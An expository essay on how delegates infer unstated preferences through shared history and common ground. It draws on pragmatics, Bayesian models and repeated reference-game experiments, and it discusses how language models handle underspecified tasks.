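# Implicit preferences and tacit knowledge in delegation: how shared context replaces explicit instructions, and how AI systems can approximate it

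## What a delegated task leaves unsaid

A delegator hands a task to a delegate, who may be a person or an AI system, and the result has to meet the delegator's standards. The instruction is nearly always much shorter than a full account of what the delegator wants. People who have worked together for years need only a few words, while strangers need many more and still get things wrong.

The head of a small charity might delegate a task by asking for "the quarterly letter to the funders, same as last time". These words are the specification, which is everything the delegator states explicitly about the task. They do not settle whether bad news comes first, whether the letter names donors, or whether it has to fit on one page. The head has a view on all of these. An implicit preference is a want like this that the delegator has not stated, and may or may not be able to state.

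Not every unstated detail hides a preference. The head may not care about the font. In *Mind the semantic gap* (2025), Horsley proposes a way to make the difference precise by measuring how much the delegate's actions surprise the delegator. If the delegator gave an action probability *p*, the surprise is −log *p*. With logarithms to base 2, an action she thought as likely as not has a surprise of one bit, and one she expected once in a thousand times has about ten. Horsley then divides by the average surprise that the delegator's own uncertainty would predict, so that where she thought every option equally likely, as with the font, every option scores the same. A two-page letter scores much higher if she strongly expected one page. Nobody would compute this for a letter, but the measure captures the idea that an implicit preference is a strong expectation that the instruction does not mention.

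### The same ten words, given to three delegates

Suppose the head gives the instruction to an assistant of five years. He has written some twenty of these letters. He was there when she cut one to a single page, and when she moved the news of a youth club's closure from the last paragraph to the first. "Same as last time" refers to work he took part in, so he has to guess about little except what is new this quarter.

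A new hire from another charity knows what funder letters generally look like and can find the last one in the shared folder. But one letter doesn't show why it was written that way, so the new hire has to guess which of its features to copy. It may be one page because the head insists on one page, or because the quarter was quiet. The bad news may come first as a matter of policy, or because that particular news was too serious to put lower down.

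The AI model in this comparison is a language model, a program that continues text by repeatedly computing a probability for each possible next fragment and picking one. Training makes the continuations useful by adjusting the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. It adjusts them first to fit an enormous body of writing and then to produce answers that human or automatic graders score highly. After training, the weights normally stay fixed and are the same for every user. The model has therefore learned a great deal about fundraising letters in general but almost certainly nothing about this head's letters.

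Anything the model learns about her has to come through the context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at one time. The window holds the instruction, the conversation so far and any attached documents. Horsley calls it the only route for context that training could not supply. If it contains only the ten-word instruction, "last time" refers to nothing. With last quarter's letter attached, the model has roughly the same information as the new hire. A memory system, software that writes notes from past sessions and returns some of them to the model in later ones, can add more.

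A sensible new hire who is stuck will ask their boss for help, but AI systems often don't ask. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) examined three research agents, which are language models that search the web over many steps and write up what they find. Given an incomplete query, they could return a well-cited answer to a broader or different question, usually without indicating that the query had left anything out.

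### Why not write it all down?

The head could write a better instruction, but only up to a point. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) recall Borges's story of cartographers whose map becomes perfectly accurate only when it is as large as the empire, and is then useless. A complete description of a picture would likewise approach the size of the picture. They think the usual mistake is leaving the wrong things unsaid rather than saying too little. Someone who asks for an image of a family at breakfast may not care what the family is eating. But if the image is for a furniture catalogue, the wood of the table matters a good deal, and nothing in the request indicates this.

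Long instructions have drawbacks too. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collected 60 plausible requirements for three jobs (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions) and varied how many it included in the model's instructions. As the list grew, the models' success at following the listed requirements fell by as much as 19%. Those models dated from 2024 and early 2025, and the drop is probably smaller now. But long instructions still take time to write, and a manager who has to write two pages to get one page back has not saved much work.

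### What both know, and know that they share

The head needs only ten words with her assistant because they share common ground, which is what both people know and know that the other knows. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, describe it as mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions, and say that people cannot begin to coordinate without a vast amount of it.

The second half of the definition matters because two people can have the same information without knowing that they share it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) gives an example in which Betty tells Fred and Barney that she will be in town tomorrow, either in separate emails or in one email to both. They learn the same thing either way, but only the joint email makes it common ground between them. Similarly, if the new hire finds the one-page rule in an old file, he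 and the head both know it, but she doesn't know that he does, so she cannot safely leave it out of her instructions.

Taken literally, the definition starts an endless regress (she knows that he knows that she knows, and so on), which nobody holds in mind in full. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a finite alternative from the philosopher David Lewis, in which common ground rests on a shared basis. This basis is an event or circumstance that both parties are aware of, and that indicates to each of them that the other is aware of it and that the fact in question holds. One example is the afternoon when the head struck out the second page while the assistant sat across the desk. Shared history, meaning the past tasks, exchanges and corrections that delegator and delegate have both taken part in, is in effect a stock of such events.

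This kind of common ground is personal because it comes from experiences that particular people shared. The encyclopedia distinguishes it from communal common ground, which people have by belonging to the same community, such as a profession or country. The assistant has both kinds with the head, while the new hire has only the communal kind, at least in the first week.

According to the encyclopedia, chatbots have no biography and share no community with their users beyond that of English speakers, so a physicist will wonder whether it is safe to mention leptons. This is out of date as a description of what models can discuss, but it has more force as a point about common ground, because someone delegating a task has little basis for knowing which assumptions the model will work from.

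Yang and colleagues tested how well models meet unstated expectations that nearly everyone in a community would share, and found that they reliably did so in 41.1% of cases. The share was 70.7% for format requirements but only 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply only in some situations. This suggests that a model is more likely to get the layout of the letter right than to handle exceptions to the donor list.

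Later tests are harder. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) gave models simulated requests such as forwarding a project's email thread to a new vendor, where any reasonable user would expect internal remarks about pricing to be removed first. The best model met every requirement in 48.3% of scenarios, but the test included only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 77 everyday tasks. Its criteria included needs that a user would reasonably expect the agent to notice, such as advice on cold weather for someone moving from Florida to Minnesota. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for the best result, passing 54.55% of tasks. Even high-scoring systems lost most of their points on research, often by claiming more than a cited page supported, so unstated needs explain only part of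 the shortfall.

These tests don't measure whether a model can tell what one particular person wants. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter had reviewers screen out requirements that only reflected an author's quirk, and Huang and colleagues exclude unexpressed preferences by definition. So they leave out details such as whether this head wants the bad news first. Training alone may not teach a model these preferences either. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026) points out that needs people never voice are unlikely to appear in the text on which models train.

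### Three reasons for leaving something out

Some things go unsaid because both sides know them. The head doesn't state the one-page limit because she knows that her assistant knows it. Gervasi, Gacitua and colleagues note in *Unpacking tacit knowledge for requirements engineering* that such understanding spares people from making everything painstakingly explicit, provided that they really do share it. The delegate has to remember what is shared. An assistant who still asks about the page limit after twenty letters is annoying rather than careful. For an AI system, remembering means having the right note in the context window when the work starts. The delegator may, out of habit, give the same ten words to a new hire who doesn't know the limit.

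Other things go unsaid because nobody thinks of them until something goes wrong. Last quarter's letter thanked every donor by name. This quarter, one donor gave on condition of anonymity. The head knows this and could say it in a sentence, but she doesn't think to mention it until she sees the name in the draft.

Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi (2016), in *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, came across a neat instance while running 34 practice interviews between a software analyst and people with an idea for a system. An art historian wanted software to help attribute paintings. Many of the photographs he needed existed only on paper, which he had not thought worth mentioning. It came out when the analyst asked whether the files were in .jpg or .tiff format. (Ferrari and colleagues call this "tacit knowledge", as software engineers often do for anything that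 a client knows and does not pass on. The narrower sense, knowledge that a person uses but cannot fully put into words, is the more useful one for delegation.)

The remedy is to ask questions, but somebody has to think of the right one. The analyst found the missing information by luck, through a question that rested on a false assumption. In *ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), seven language models interviewed a simulated client about a website in 101 scenarios. The best model drew out 32% of the client's unstated requirements. Persistence did not help much, as GPT-5.2 used nearly all of its 20 permitted turns and uncovered 13%. Every model uncovered about 1% or less of the visual style requirements. The simulated client had these written down and could have answered, but the models largely ignored the subject. Questions to the delegator cannot fill every gap. In one of Ferrari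 and colleagues' interviews, about a smart elevator, neither party thought of safety certification.

Delegators also have standards that they recognise on sight but cannot put into words. The head can easily ask for bad news first, but it is harder to explain how to word it so that funders hear candour and not a plea for rescue. She reads a draft, says that it sounds too sorry for itself, and changes two sentences, but she could not have given the rule beforehand. As the philosopher Michael Polanyi put it, we know more than we can tell. Participants in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) had the same problem when grading the output of language models. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one of them said. They needed criteria to grade the output, but had to start grading to find out what their criteria were.

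Asking questions works poorly here, because the head would need to see a draft to answer them. Examples such as old letters, rejected drafts and the head's own edits work better. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives some large-scale support for this. In all seven fields studied, from mathematics to humour, models that learned directly from texts and people's verdicts on them predicted those verdicts better than models confined to written criteria. However, these were shared tastes. The paper's equation groups one person's taste with noise, in a term the researchers set aside.

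An item can move from one of these groups to another. Once the head has caught the donor's name in a draft, his anonymity is common ground between her and the assistant, and neither will need to mention it next quarter. The new hire still won't know about it if he was out that day.

### Facts, standards and consent

Knowing the head's standards means being able to predict what she would change in the draft. A memory system could hold hundreds of other facts about her, such as that she trained as an accountant, leaves at five and cannot stand one of the trustees, and the assistant could still get the letter wrong.

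Authorization is the delegator's consent to a kind of action, which is different from liking its result. The head may be delighted if the letter reaches the funders today, and still not have told anyone to send it. *AM-Bench* (2026), a study of AI agents working from incomplete instructions, advises users to specify beforehand which data an agent may access, which operations it may perform and which changes need approval, rather than leaving the agent to infer these limits from the goal. Permission to inspect a report, for instance, does not include permission to open the records behind it. Similarly, the charity's permission to consult the donor list would not include permission to write to the donors. The advice is based on the study's findings, but the researchers did not test whether it helps.

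### Two questions

Horsley devised the surprise measure for a thought experiment called the Game of Delegation, in which an agent plays cards with your money. The deck and the scoring rules are random and new. You know the rules but the agent doesn't, and you have time to explain only a fraction of them. You may not want the highest score, since you might prefer that a friend wins. How well the game goes depends on how efficiently you explain, which depends on what you and the agent already know about each other.

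The head of the charity does something similar every quarter, when she asks her assistant for a letter in ten words and he understands what she wants. It took him five years and about twenty letters to learn to work from so little. The first question is why this works, including how he uses the history they share, how that history came to replace instructions, and when it misleads him. The second is how far an AI system can acquire a comparable understanding of her through conversation, feedback and memory, when its weights are the same for every user and everything it knows about her must fit into a context window.

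## How a delegate infers what an instruction omits

The sociologist Harold Garfinkel asked his students to write out an ordinary conversation in two columns, with the speakers' words on the left and what they understood each other to be talking about on the right. In one exchange from his *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967), a student told his wife that their son Dana had managed to put a penny in a parking meter without being lifted up. She asked, "Did you take him to the record store?"

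A stranger would think that she had changed the subject, but the right-hand column explains the step. Dana was four, and until then he had always needed lifting. If he had fed a meter, his father must have parked somewhere with him in the car. She already knew that her husband had stopped at the record store, either on his way to the nursery school or on his way home, and Dana would have been with him only on the way home. So she was asking which it was. (It was on the way there. On the way home, with Dana, he had stopped at the shoe repair shop for laces.)

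According to Garfinkel, each of them treated a remark as a sign of a larger pattern of events and used what they already knew of that pattern to decide what the remark meant. The assistant at the charity interprets "same as last time" in much the same way. The phrase refers to a letter, and he uses what he knows about the head to work out which features of that letter she has in mind.

### What a cooperative speaker would have said

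In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice explained how a hearer can infer from a speaker's words something the speaker did not say. His cooperative principle is that people in a conversation generally contribute what its accepted purpose requires at that point. Under this principle, more specific maxims hold that speakers should give as much information as the purpose needs and no more, say only what they believe and have evidence for, be relevant, and be clear. He thought that people expect the same of each other when they work together. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six.

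The hearer assumes the speaker is cooperating and works out what the speaker must think for that to be true. In one of Grice's examples, a motorist says he is out of petrol and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The reply would be irrelevant if the passer-by thought the garage was shut, so the motorist can conclude that, as far as the passer-by knows, it may well be open and have petrol to sell. Grice called something conveyed in this way a conversational implicature.

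Leaving something out can have the same effect. Grice imagines a tutor's reference for a pupil who has applied for a job in philosophy. The tutor writes only that the pupil's English is excellent and that he attended tutorials regularly. The tutor knows the pupil's work and knows that the reader wants to hear about it. The reader would expect a tutor with a good pupil to praise that work, so he concludes that this pupil is no good at philosophy.

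A delegate can use the same reasoning to infer what an instruction omits. Last quarter, the head moved the news of the youth club's closure to the first paragraph. There is bad news again this quarter, and she would have said so if she wanted it lower down. Her assistant can therefore take "same as last time" to mean that the bad news goes first.

Grice required that a hearer be able to support such a conclusion with an argument, even if he reached it by intuition. In Grice's account, the argument draws on the ordinary meaning of the words and what they refer to, the cooperative principle, the context, and other background knowledge. It also relies on both people having all of this available and knowing or assuming that they do. A new hire understands the words and will assume that his boss is cooperating, but he lacks most of the background, and she can't be sure that he has any of it.

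### The inference as a formula

Grice's account does not tell the delegate how confident to be. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, does:

P(standard | instruction, history) ∝ P(instruction | standard, history) × P(standard | history)

A "standard" here is one candidate for what the delegator wants, such as a one-page letter with the bad news first. The left side is the probability the delegate gives that candidate after hearing the instruction, given the history he shares with the delegator. On the right, P(standard | history) is the prior, the probability he gave the candidate before she spoke. P(instruction | standard, history) is the likelihood, the probability that she would have used these words if she wanted this. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the delegate multiplies the two terms for every candidate, then scales the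 results to add up to one.

Shared history affects both terms on the right. It narrows the prior, because a delegate who has written twenty letters for the head knows that she rarely wants two pages. It also sharpens the likelihood, because he knows what she would have bothered to mention.

Some invented numbers show how much the likelihood can matter. Suppose it has been an eventful quarter, and the assistant thinks there is a 20% chance that the head will want two pages this time. He also knows that she nearly always mentions a change. If she wanted one page, she would give the bare ten-word instruction 95% of the time, but if she wanted two, she would do so only 5% of the time. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 for one page and 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 for two. One page is now 76 times as likely as two, so he can be 98.7% sure that she wants one.

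The new hire starts out 50% sure that his boss wants one page rather than two, and he does not know whether she usually mentions length. He might guess that she would give the instruction without a length 60% of the time if she wanted one page and 40% of the time if she wanted two. Hearing it then makes him only 60% sure that she wants one page. He heard the same ten words, but he learned very little from her not mentioning length.

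A delegate can also read too much into silence. The head didn't think of the donor who had asked for anonymity, so she didn't mention him. She would have used the same ten words whether or not a donor had made that request, so her silence was no evidence of whether one had. An assistant who took it to mean that nothing had changed would be wrongly assuming that she had checked.

Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, set out a common way to calculate the likelihood when a speaker has to pick out an object for a listener. The speaker gives each possible utterance *u* for an object *o* a score:

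U(u; o) = (1 − w) · log L(o | u) − w · c(u)

L(o | u) is the probability that a listener who took the words literally would choose the right object. The effort of producing the utterance is c(u), which is higher for longer utterances, and *w* is the weight the speaker puts on saving effort. The probability that she chooses an utterance is proportional to exp(α · U), where U is the utterance's score and a larger α means that she more reliably chooses the one with the best score. The listener reasons backwards from what she said. A delegator in a hurry has a high *w*, so she leaves things out even when they matter, and a delegate who knows this should infer less from what is missing.

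In the simplest version of this model, words mean the same to everyone. In the version by Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, people start with expectations drawn from their whole community and adjust them as they learn about each partner. The new hire is still at the start of this process, so he relies on what heads of charities usually want. A language model without notes on the head is in much the same position, with expectations drawn from other people's letters.

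Picking an object from a small display is much simpler than writing a letter, because nobody could list every standard a letter might have to meet. Garfinkel would object more fundamentally, since he denied that a common understanding is a measurable amount of agreement, or that speakers choose from a set of meanings fixed in advance. In the conversations he studied, people often waited to hear what came next before deciding what an earlier remark had meant. Similarly, the head may have no view on how to describe a merger until she reads the draft. The formula suits choices she has already made, such as the page limit, better than those she will make when she sees the result.

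### Three choices about the letter

We can calculate the gain from familiarity for the simpler choices. Suppose only three questions are open: whether the bad news comes first, whether the letter names donors, and whether it has to fit on one page. Each has two answers, so there are eight possible combinations. A stranger with no idea what the head wants has a one in eight chance, or 12.5%, of getting all three right. His uncertainty is 3 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

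A familiar delegate is 90% sure of each choice. If he has probability *p* of being right about a yes/no choice, his remaining uncertainty is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 0.469 bits at 90%. Three such choices leave him with about 1.41 bits of uncertainty, and his chance of getting them all right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%.

| How sure the delegate is of each choice | Bits left over three choices | Chance of getting all three right | Chance of getting twenty right |
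|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 12.5% | about one in a million |
| 90% | 1.41 | 72.9% | 12.2% |
| 99% | 0.24 | 97.0% | 81.8% |

In the last column, where there are twenty choices to make, a delegate who is 90% sure of each does no better than the stranger did with three. A real letter involves many more than three choices, although most of them matter less than these. The head can stop reading her assistant's drafts only if he is close to certain about nearly everything she cares about, or if she can accept an occasional mistake.

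These figures all assume that the choices are independent, so that knowing one tells the delegate nothing about the others. Real preferences tend to go together. For example, a head who insists on one page may also leave out the donors' names to save space. If the assistant is right about each of the three choices 90% of the time, he gets all three right between 70% and 90% of the time. The figure is 90% if he is wrong only when she has changed her whole approach, and 70% if no two of his mistakes ever coincide.

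The stranger can gain more from such links. If he knows from other charities that funder letters are either short and blunt or long and warm, one bit of information settles all three choices, and he has an even chance of getting them all right without it. The calculation also assumes that the delegate is right as often as he expects to be. An assistant who feels 90% sure of each choice but is right only 70% of the time will get all three right in about a third of his letters.

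### What the delegator has to know

A delegate can know exactly what the delegator wants and still misread her, because she chooses her words according to what she thinks he knows. If she overestimates his knowledge, she leaves out things he needs. She may also underestimate it and write more than she has to, which can mislead him too. Grice observed that a hearer who gets more information than necessary may think the excess has some particular point. An assistant who has written twenty one-page letters and is then told "and keep it to one page" may well wonder what was wrong with the last one.

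Clark and Marshall, in *Definite reference and mutual knowledge*, show how a reference can fail even when two people know the same facts. Ann and Bob read in the early edition of the newspaper that *A Day at the Races* is playing at the Roxy that night. The late edition corrects this to *Monkey Business*. Bob sees the correction and circles it in red. Ann later sees the circled correction, but Bob has no way of knowing that she has. When she asks him whether he has ever seen the movie showing at the Roxy tonight, he may think she means *A Day at the Races*.

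Ann and Bob both know that the film is *Monkey Business*, and Ann knows that Bob knows. But Bob thinks she has seen only the early edition, so he will probably take her to mean *A Day at the Races*.

The same thing could easily happen with the letter. Suppose a trustee took the donors' names out of last quarter's letter after the head had approved it. The head and the assistant each noticed, but neither mentioned it. When the head asks for "same as last time", she means the letter that went out. The assistant thinks she never saw the trustee's version, so he puts the names back.

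Adding more layers of knowledge does not solve the problem, and Clark and Marshall remark that people easily lose track of anything beyond the fourth. They think people normally rely on a shared basis, such as the afternoon when the head struck out the second page. The weaker that basis, the more each person has to assume about the other. If she only copied him into an email about the page limit, she has to assume he read it.

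Clark and Marshall connect this with David Lewis's theory of convention. Lewis started from a puzzle in which two people have to meet in New York but haven't agreed on a place and can't communicate. Each wants to go where the other will go, which depends on where the other expects him to go, and so on. If they keep meeting at the lost-and-found booth in Grand Central Station, their expectations grow stronger and meeting there becomes their convention. Another place would have worked as well if both had expected it.

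The head and her assistant have a convention of this kind, that if she doesn't mention the length, she wants one page. It works because she expects him to take her silence that way, and he expects her to expect it. Conventions can form within minutes, as when pairs who repeatedly describe the same abstract figures to each other develop shorthand for them. But the head can't count on the one-page convention with the new hire.

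There is evidence that speakers give more information when they are unsure what a listener knows. In *The division of labor in communication* (Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman, 2018), people described an object for a partner to pick out. In some rounds, covers hid part of the display from the speaker but not from the partner, so there might be similar objects that only the partner could see. Speakers gave more informative descriptions in those rounds without being told to. Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman compare this to pointing out your dog in a busy park. You might say "the little terrier with the blue collar" even if you can see only one dog, because your friend may be able to see others. A head who is unsure what the new hire knows should write him a longer instruction for the same reason.

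### Starting from one's own viewpoint

People are worse at this than the theory might suggest. Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000), in *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, sat a participant and a "director" on opposite sides of an upright grid with 16 slots. The director told the participant which objects to move. Some slots were closed on the director's side, so only the participant could see their contents. In one arrangement, the participant saw three candles, but the director saw only the two larger ones. When the director asked for "the small candle", he could only have meant the smaller of those two.

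In 23% of trials where the hidden slot held a rival to the object the director meant, the participant reached for the rival, which the director could not see, and in 17% the participant moved it. Nobody reached for the hidden slot when it held something unrelated, such as a toy monkey. Eye-tracking showed that even participants who chose correctly often considered the hidden object. On average, participants took about 1.4 seconds longer to settle on the right object when the hidden slot held a rival.

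In a second experiment, participants put the objects into the hidden slots themselves and still reached for them in 20% of trials, which makes it less likely that they had just lost track of what the director could see. They seemed to be trying to take the director's view into account, since just before the instruction they looked mostly at objects that both people could see. Keysar and colleagues concluded that listeners sometimes start from their own view and then correct it using what they know about the speaker's. Participants were often slow to make this correction, and in some trials they didn't make it at all.

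An assistant might make this mistake after spending a month improving the letter's template in a file that the head has never opened. He now thinks of that file as the latest letter, so when she says "last time", he may start from it even though he knows she hasn't seen it.

Delegators, like delegates, can rely too much on their own perspective. The head knows one donor's wish to stay anonymous so well that she may not realize nobody has told the new hire. Ryskin (2020) cites evidence that speakers and listeners are both influenced by their own perspective, but also adapt to what their partner knows. Recent models account for this by giving some weight to each perspective.

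A good objection to these experiments is that the director worked from a script. Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman repeated a 2003 version of the task with both scripted and unscripted directors. The scripted instructions were less informative than what unscripted directors said when they knew that some objects were hidden from them. A participant who expected normal cooperation therefore had less reason to keep checking what the director could see. Participants with a scripted director also made fewer errors as the game went on, as expected if they were learning how little help they would get.

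*Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use* argues that apparent failures to use theory of mind are really successes. That seems too strong, because a listener who moves a candle he knows the speaker can't see has still moved the wrong candle. The paper's more convincing point is that a listener's effort depends on how much effort he expects from the speaker. In delegation, people learn what to expect by working together. After a few letters, the new hire will know whether the head mentions exceptions, and he can check more carefully if she doesn't.

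Another reply is that people don't need to get everything right the first time, because feedback lets them correct errors. Keysar and colleagues themselves note that starting from one's own view takes little effort, and that a partner will often notice a mistake and correct it. Clark and Marshall similarly allow that Ann may sometimes guess at what Bob knows and rephrase if he looks puzzled.

Feedback is central to Clark and Brennan's account of conversation. In a process they call grounding, what one person says enters common ground only when the other gives evidence of having understood it, for instance by nodding or giving an answer that fits. In one recorded exchange, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. "Have a car?" she says. He says yes, and only then does she answer the question. People in conversation aim for an understanding that is good enough for their purposes,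 and try to keep their combined effort low. Saying something rough and letting the other person ask can take less work overall than planning a perfect sentence. Clark and Brennan think Grice's maxims about length leave this out, because the maxims rest on the assumption that speakers get it right on their own.

But feedback works best when it comes quickly. Someone who picks up the wrong candle can hear about it within seconds. An assistant may work on the letter for a day before the head sees that he has misread her instruction. If the letter goes out without her reading it, she may hear about the mistake from a funder. He can avoid some of this by taking a few seconds to check his interpretation with her before he starts ("one page, bad news first?").

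A delegate can't ask about everything an instruction omits. In one of Garfinkel's exercises, 23 students asked friends and acquaintances to clarify ordinary remarks, without explaining why. When a woman mentioned that she'd had a flat tire, the student asked what she meant. "A flat tire is a flat tire," she replied, and called it a crazy question. Another student's husband said he was tired, and she asked whether he meant physically, mentally or just bored. A few questions later he told her to drop dead. People expect those who know them to understand most of what they leave out, so a delegate who checks every point soon annoys the delegator.

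## How repeated work shortens instructions

On the first letter, it is normal for the new hire to ask the head how long it should be, but the same question would annoy her on the twentieth. Once she says one page, neither of them has to raise it again. Psychologists study how this happens by giving pairs of people the same small job several times and recording what they say.

The classic experiment is in *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986). Two students sat on opposite sides of a screen, each with the same 12 cards. Each card showed a tangram, a figure made from the geometric pieces of a Chinese puzzle. The figures looked vaguely like people or animals but had no standard names. One student, the director, had his cards in a set order and had to get the other, the matcher, to arrange hers the same way. They could talk as much as they liked. Each pair did this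 six times in about 25 minutes, with a new order each time.

Eight pairs took part. In the first round, directors used an average of 41 words per figure over 3.7 speaking turns. By the sixth round, they used 8 words and about one turn. The steepest drop came between the first and second rounds. Pairs put only 2% of the figures in the wrong place.

One director's description of a single figure got shorter over repeated rounds. In the first round, he said it looked like someone ice skating, except with two arms sticking out in front. In the second, he asked, "the person ice skating that has two arms?", and in the third he said much the same as a statement. From the fourth round on, he called it "the ice skater".

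### Agreeing on a description before shortening it

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs divide each of these exchanges into a presentation and an acceptance. The director presents a description, and the matcher can accept it by saying "okay" or by letting the conversation move on. She can also reject it, or postpone judgment with a doubtful "okay" until she has heard more.

If the matcher doesn't accept the description, one of them has to change it. The director might correct himself or add a detail. The matcher might suggest a detail ("kind of standing up?") or a different description. They judge each new version the same way until they both accept one. This is the grounding process that Clark and Brennan describe. Because the rounds repeat, we can also see what happens to a description after it is accepted.

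Sometimes the pair keeps the matcher's description. One director described a figure as a person carrying something that stuck out to the left, like an upside-down hat. The matcher asked if he meant the guy pointing to the left. He did, and he used that phrase in the next round. An assistant can also supply the shorthand, if the head picks up a phrase the assistant used to describe a draft.

The pair has to accept a description before shortening it because the short version depends on both people seeing the figure the same way. Some people saw the "ice skater" figure as a ballerina, and others as a person with one leg sticking out behind. If the director opens with "the ice skater", a matcher who sees a ballerina might look for a different card. Once she has agreed that the figure looks like someone skating, those words are enough to remind her.

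Directors behaved as if they knew this. In the first round they said what each figure looked like, and they switched to phrases beginning with "the" only later. But in a pilot experiment with pictures of six common animals, many directors said "the zebra" or "the bear" straight away, because they could count on the matcher to see the same animal in the picture. Similarly, the head can ask anyone for a letter, but she can say "same as last time" only to someone who has already agreed with her about what mattered in the last one.

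Practice alone does not explain the shortening. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs cite evidence that people shorten their descriptions less when they talk into a tape recorder. *From partners to populations*, by Hawkins and colleagues, cites another experiment, in which people repeatedly described the same things for an imagined partner who would read the descriptions later. Their descriptions did not get shorter, and some got longer.

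A larger replication also suggests that directors respond to evidence of understanding. Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2019), in *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games*, analysed 83 pairs who played the game online by text chat. After each figure, the director saw which one the matcher had clicked. Directors shortened a figure's description more if the matcher had got that figure right in the previous round than if she had got it wrong. A mistake on one figure did not lead them to write more about the next one, so they weren't just being more careful overall. The share of matchers who sent at least one message fell from 75% in the first round to 4% in the last.

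In the replication, whole phrases tended to drop out together, and the words most likely to survive were those that the director had at first used for only one figure. If half the figures contain a diamond, "rabbit" is more likely to survive than "diamond". The most distinctive word in a first description was still in use in the last round between 24% and 31% of the time, compared with 3% to 7% for a word picked at random. Each pair settled on stable labels, but these varied widely from pair to pair. If the head and her assistant have a name for an old letter, it probably refers to whatever set that letter apart, such as the youth club's closure.

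To explain why speakers start with a long description, Hawkins and colleagues use a formula that weighs the chance of being understood against the effort of speaking. Suppose there are two objects, and the speaker is 55% sure that a certain word will point the listener to the right one. If he uses that word alone, there is a 45% chance that it will point to the wrong one.

If the speaker adds a second word he is equally unsure of, there is about a 30% chance that both words point to the right object (0.55 × 0.55) and a 20% chance that both point to the wrong one. The other half of the time they conflict, and the listener learns nothing. The second word cuts the risk of misleading her from 45% to 20%, so it is worth saying. After a few successes, the speaker is nearly sure of each word, and the second is no longer worth saying.

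All this relies on the listener's "okay" being honest. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs point out that she may pretend to understand. Rejecting a description can offend the speaker or make the listener look slow, and it means more work for both, so she may let it pass and hope it becomes clear later. Rank probably makes this worse. In a study they cite, job interviewers often interrupted the main conversation to clear something up, but applicants never did. A new hire might nod when the head asks for "the usual tone" without knowing what that is. The head would then think they had agreed on the tone and leave it out of the next instruction.

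### Shorthand between particular people

The psychologists Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark called a label like "the ice skater" a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement between particular partners on how to refer to something. Hawkins and colleagues describe an experiment by Brennan and Clark in which people called a shoe "the shoe" when it was the only one in view, and switched to "the pennyloafer" when other shoes appeared. After the other shoes went away, many people kept saying "the pennyloafer", which had worked with their partner, although "the shoe" would have been enough.

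Pacts can be hard for outsiders to follow. In 1989, Schober and Clark found that overhearers did worse than the people in the conversation. The final labels often meant nothing to people who had missed the first descriptions.

Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, studied what happens when one of these outsiders becomes the new partner. A director played six rounds with one matcher and then six with another, who had spent the first six in one of four places. The table shows how the director's first round with the second matcher went.

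| Second matcher during the first six rounds | Director's words per figure | Time for the round |
|---|---|---|
| Sat silently beside the director | 15 | 70 seconds |
| Watched and listened by video from another room | 23 | 128 seconds |
| Did an unrelated task in another room | 30 | 196 seconds |
| Sat behind the director, able to hear but not to see the cards | 46 | 217 seconds |

Directors had shortened their descriptions to between 8 and 11 words per figure with their first partners. All of them used more words after switching partners, but how many more depended on where the new partner had been during the earlier rounds. Hearing the descriptions without seeing the cards did not help.

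In the first two rows, the matcher who watched by video had seen and heard everything that the silent companion had, and the director knew this. Still, directors used phrases like "the ice skater" as often as before only with the companion. With the matcher who had watched by video, they used such phrases for half of the figures, down from 89% with the previous partner.

Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark think this is because the companion was part of the conversation. He and the director could see each other, so the director could take the companion's silence as a sign that he was following. The director couldn't infer this from the silence of someone in another room. There were only eight groups in each condition, so the exact differences are uncertain. But if the head wants a new hire to learn her shorthand, she should probably have him sit in while she and the assistant go through a draft, instead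 of forwarding him their emails.

The director's own experience helped surprisingly little. Directors started at 41 words per figure with their first partner and at 30 with a second partner who was new to the task, and the number then fell at much the same rate as before. None of them took the obvious shortcut of identifying a figure once and announcing a short name to use from then on.

If shorthand always stayed between two people, no team or profession could have its own. Hawkins and colleagues explain how it spreads with the same model, because what a speaker learns about one partner also changes what he expects of everyone else. Let φₖ be what words mean to partner *k*, Θ what they tend to mean in the community, and Dₖ what has happened in conversations with *k*. Bayes' rule then gives:

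P(φₖ, Θ | Dₖ) ∝ P(Dₖ | φₖ) × P(φₖ | Θ) × P(Θ)

The first term on the right measures how well a guess about this partner fits what he has said and done. The second is how likely such a partner is in a community of that kind, and the third is how plausible that view of the community was to begin with. If one partner understands "martini" as the name of a figure, that may be peculiar to him, so the speaker learns a lot about him and only a little about everyone else. If a second and third partner also understand it that way, the name is probably common in the community.

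They tested this with 23 groups of four people, each of whom played with the other three in turn. As before, descriptions got shorter as two partners kept playing and longer again when the partner changed. But people's first descriptions for each new partner were shorter than their first descriptions for the previous one, and people who were not currently playing together increasingly used the same words.

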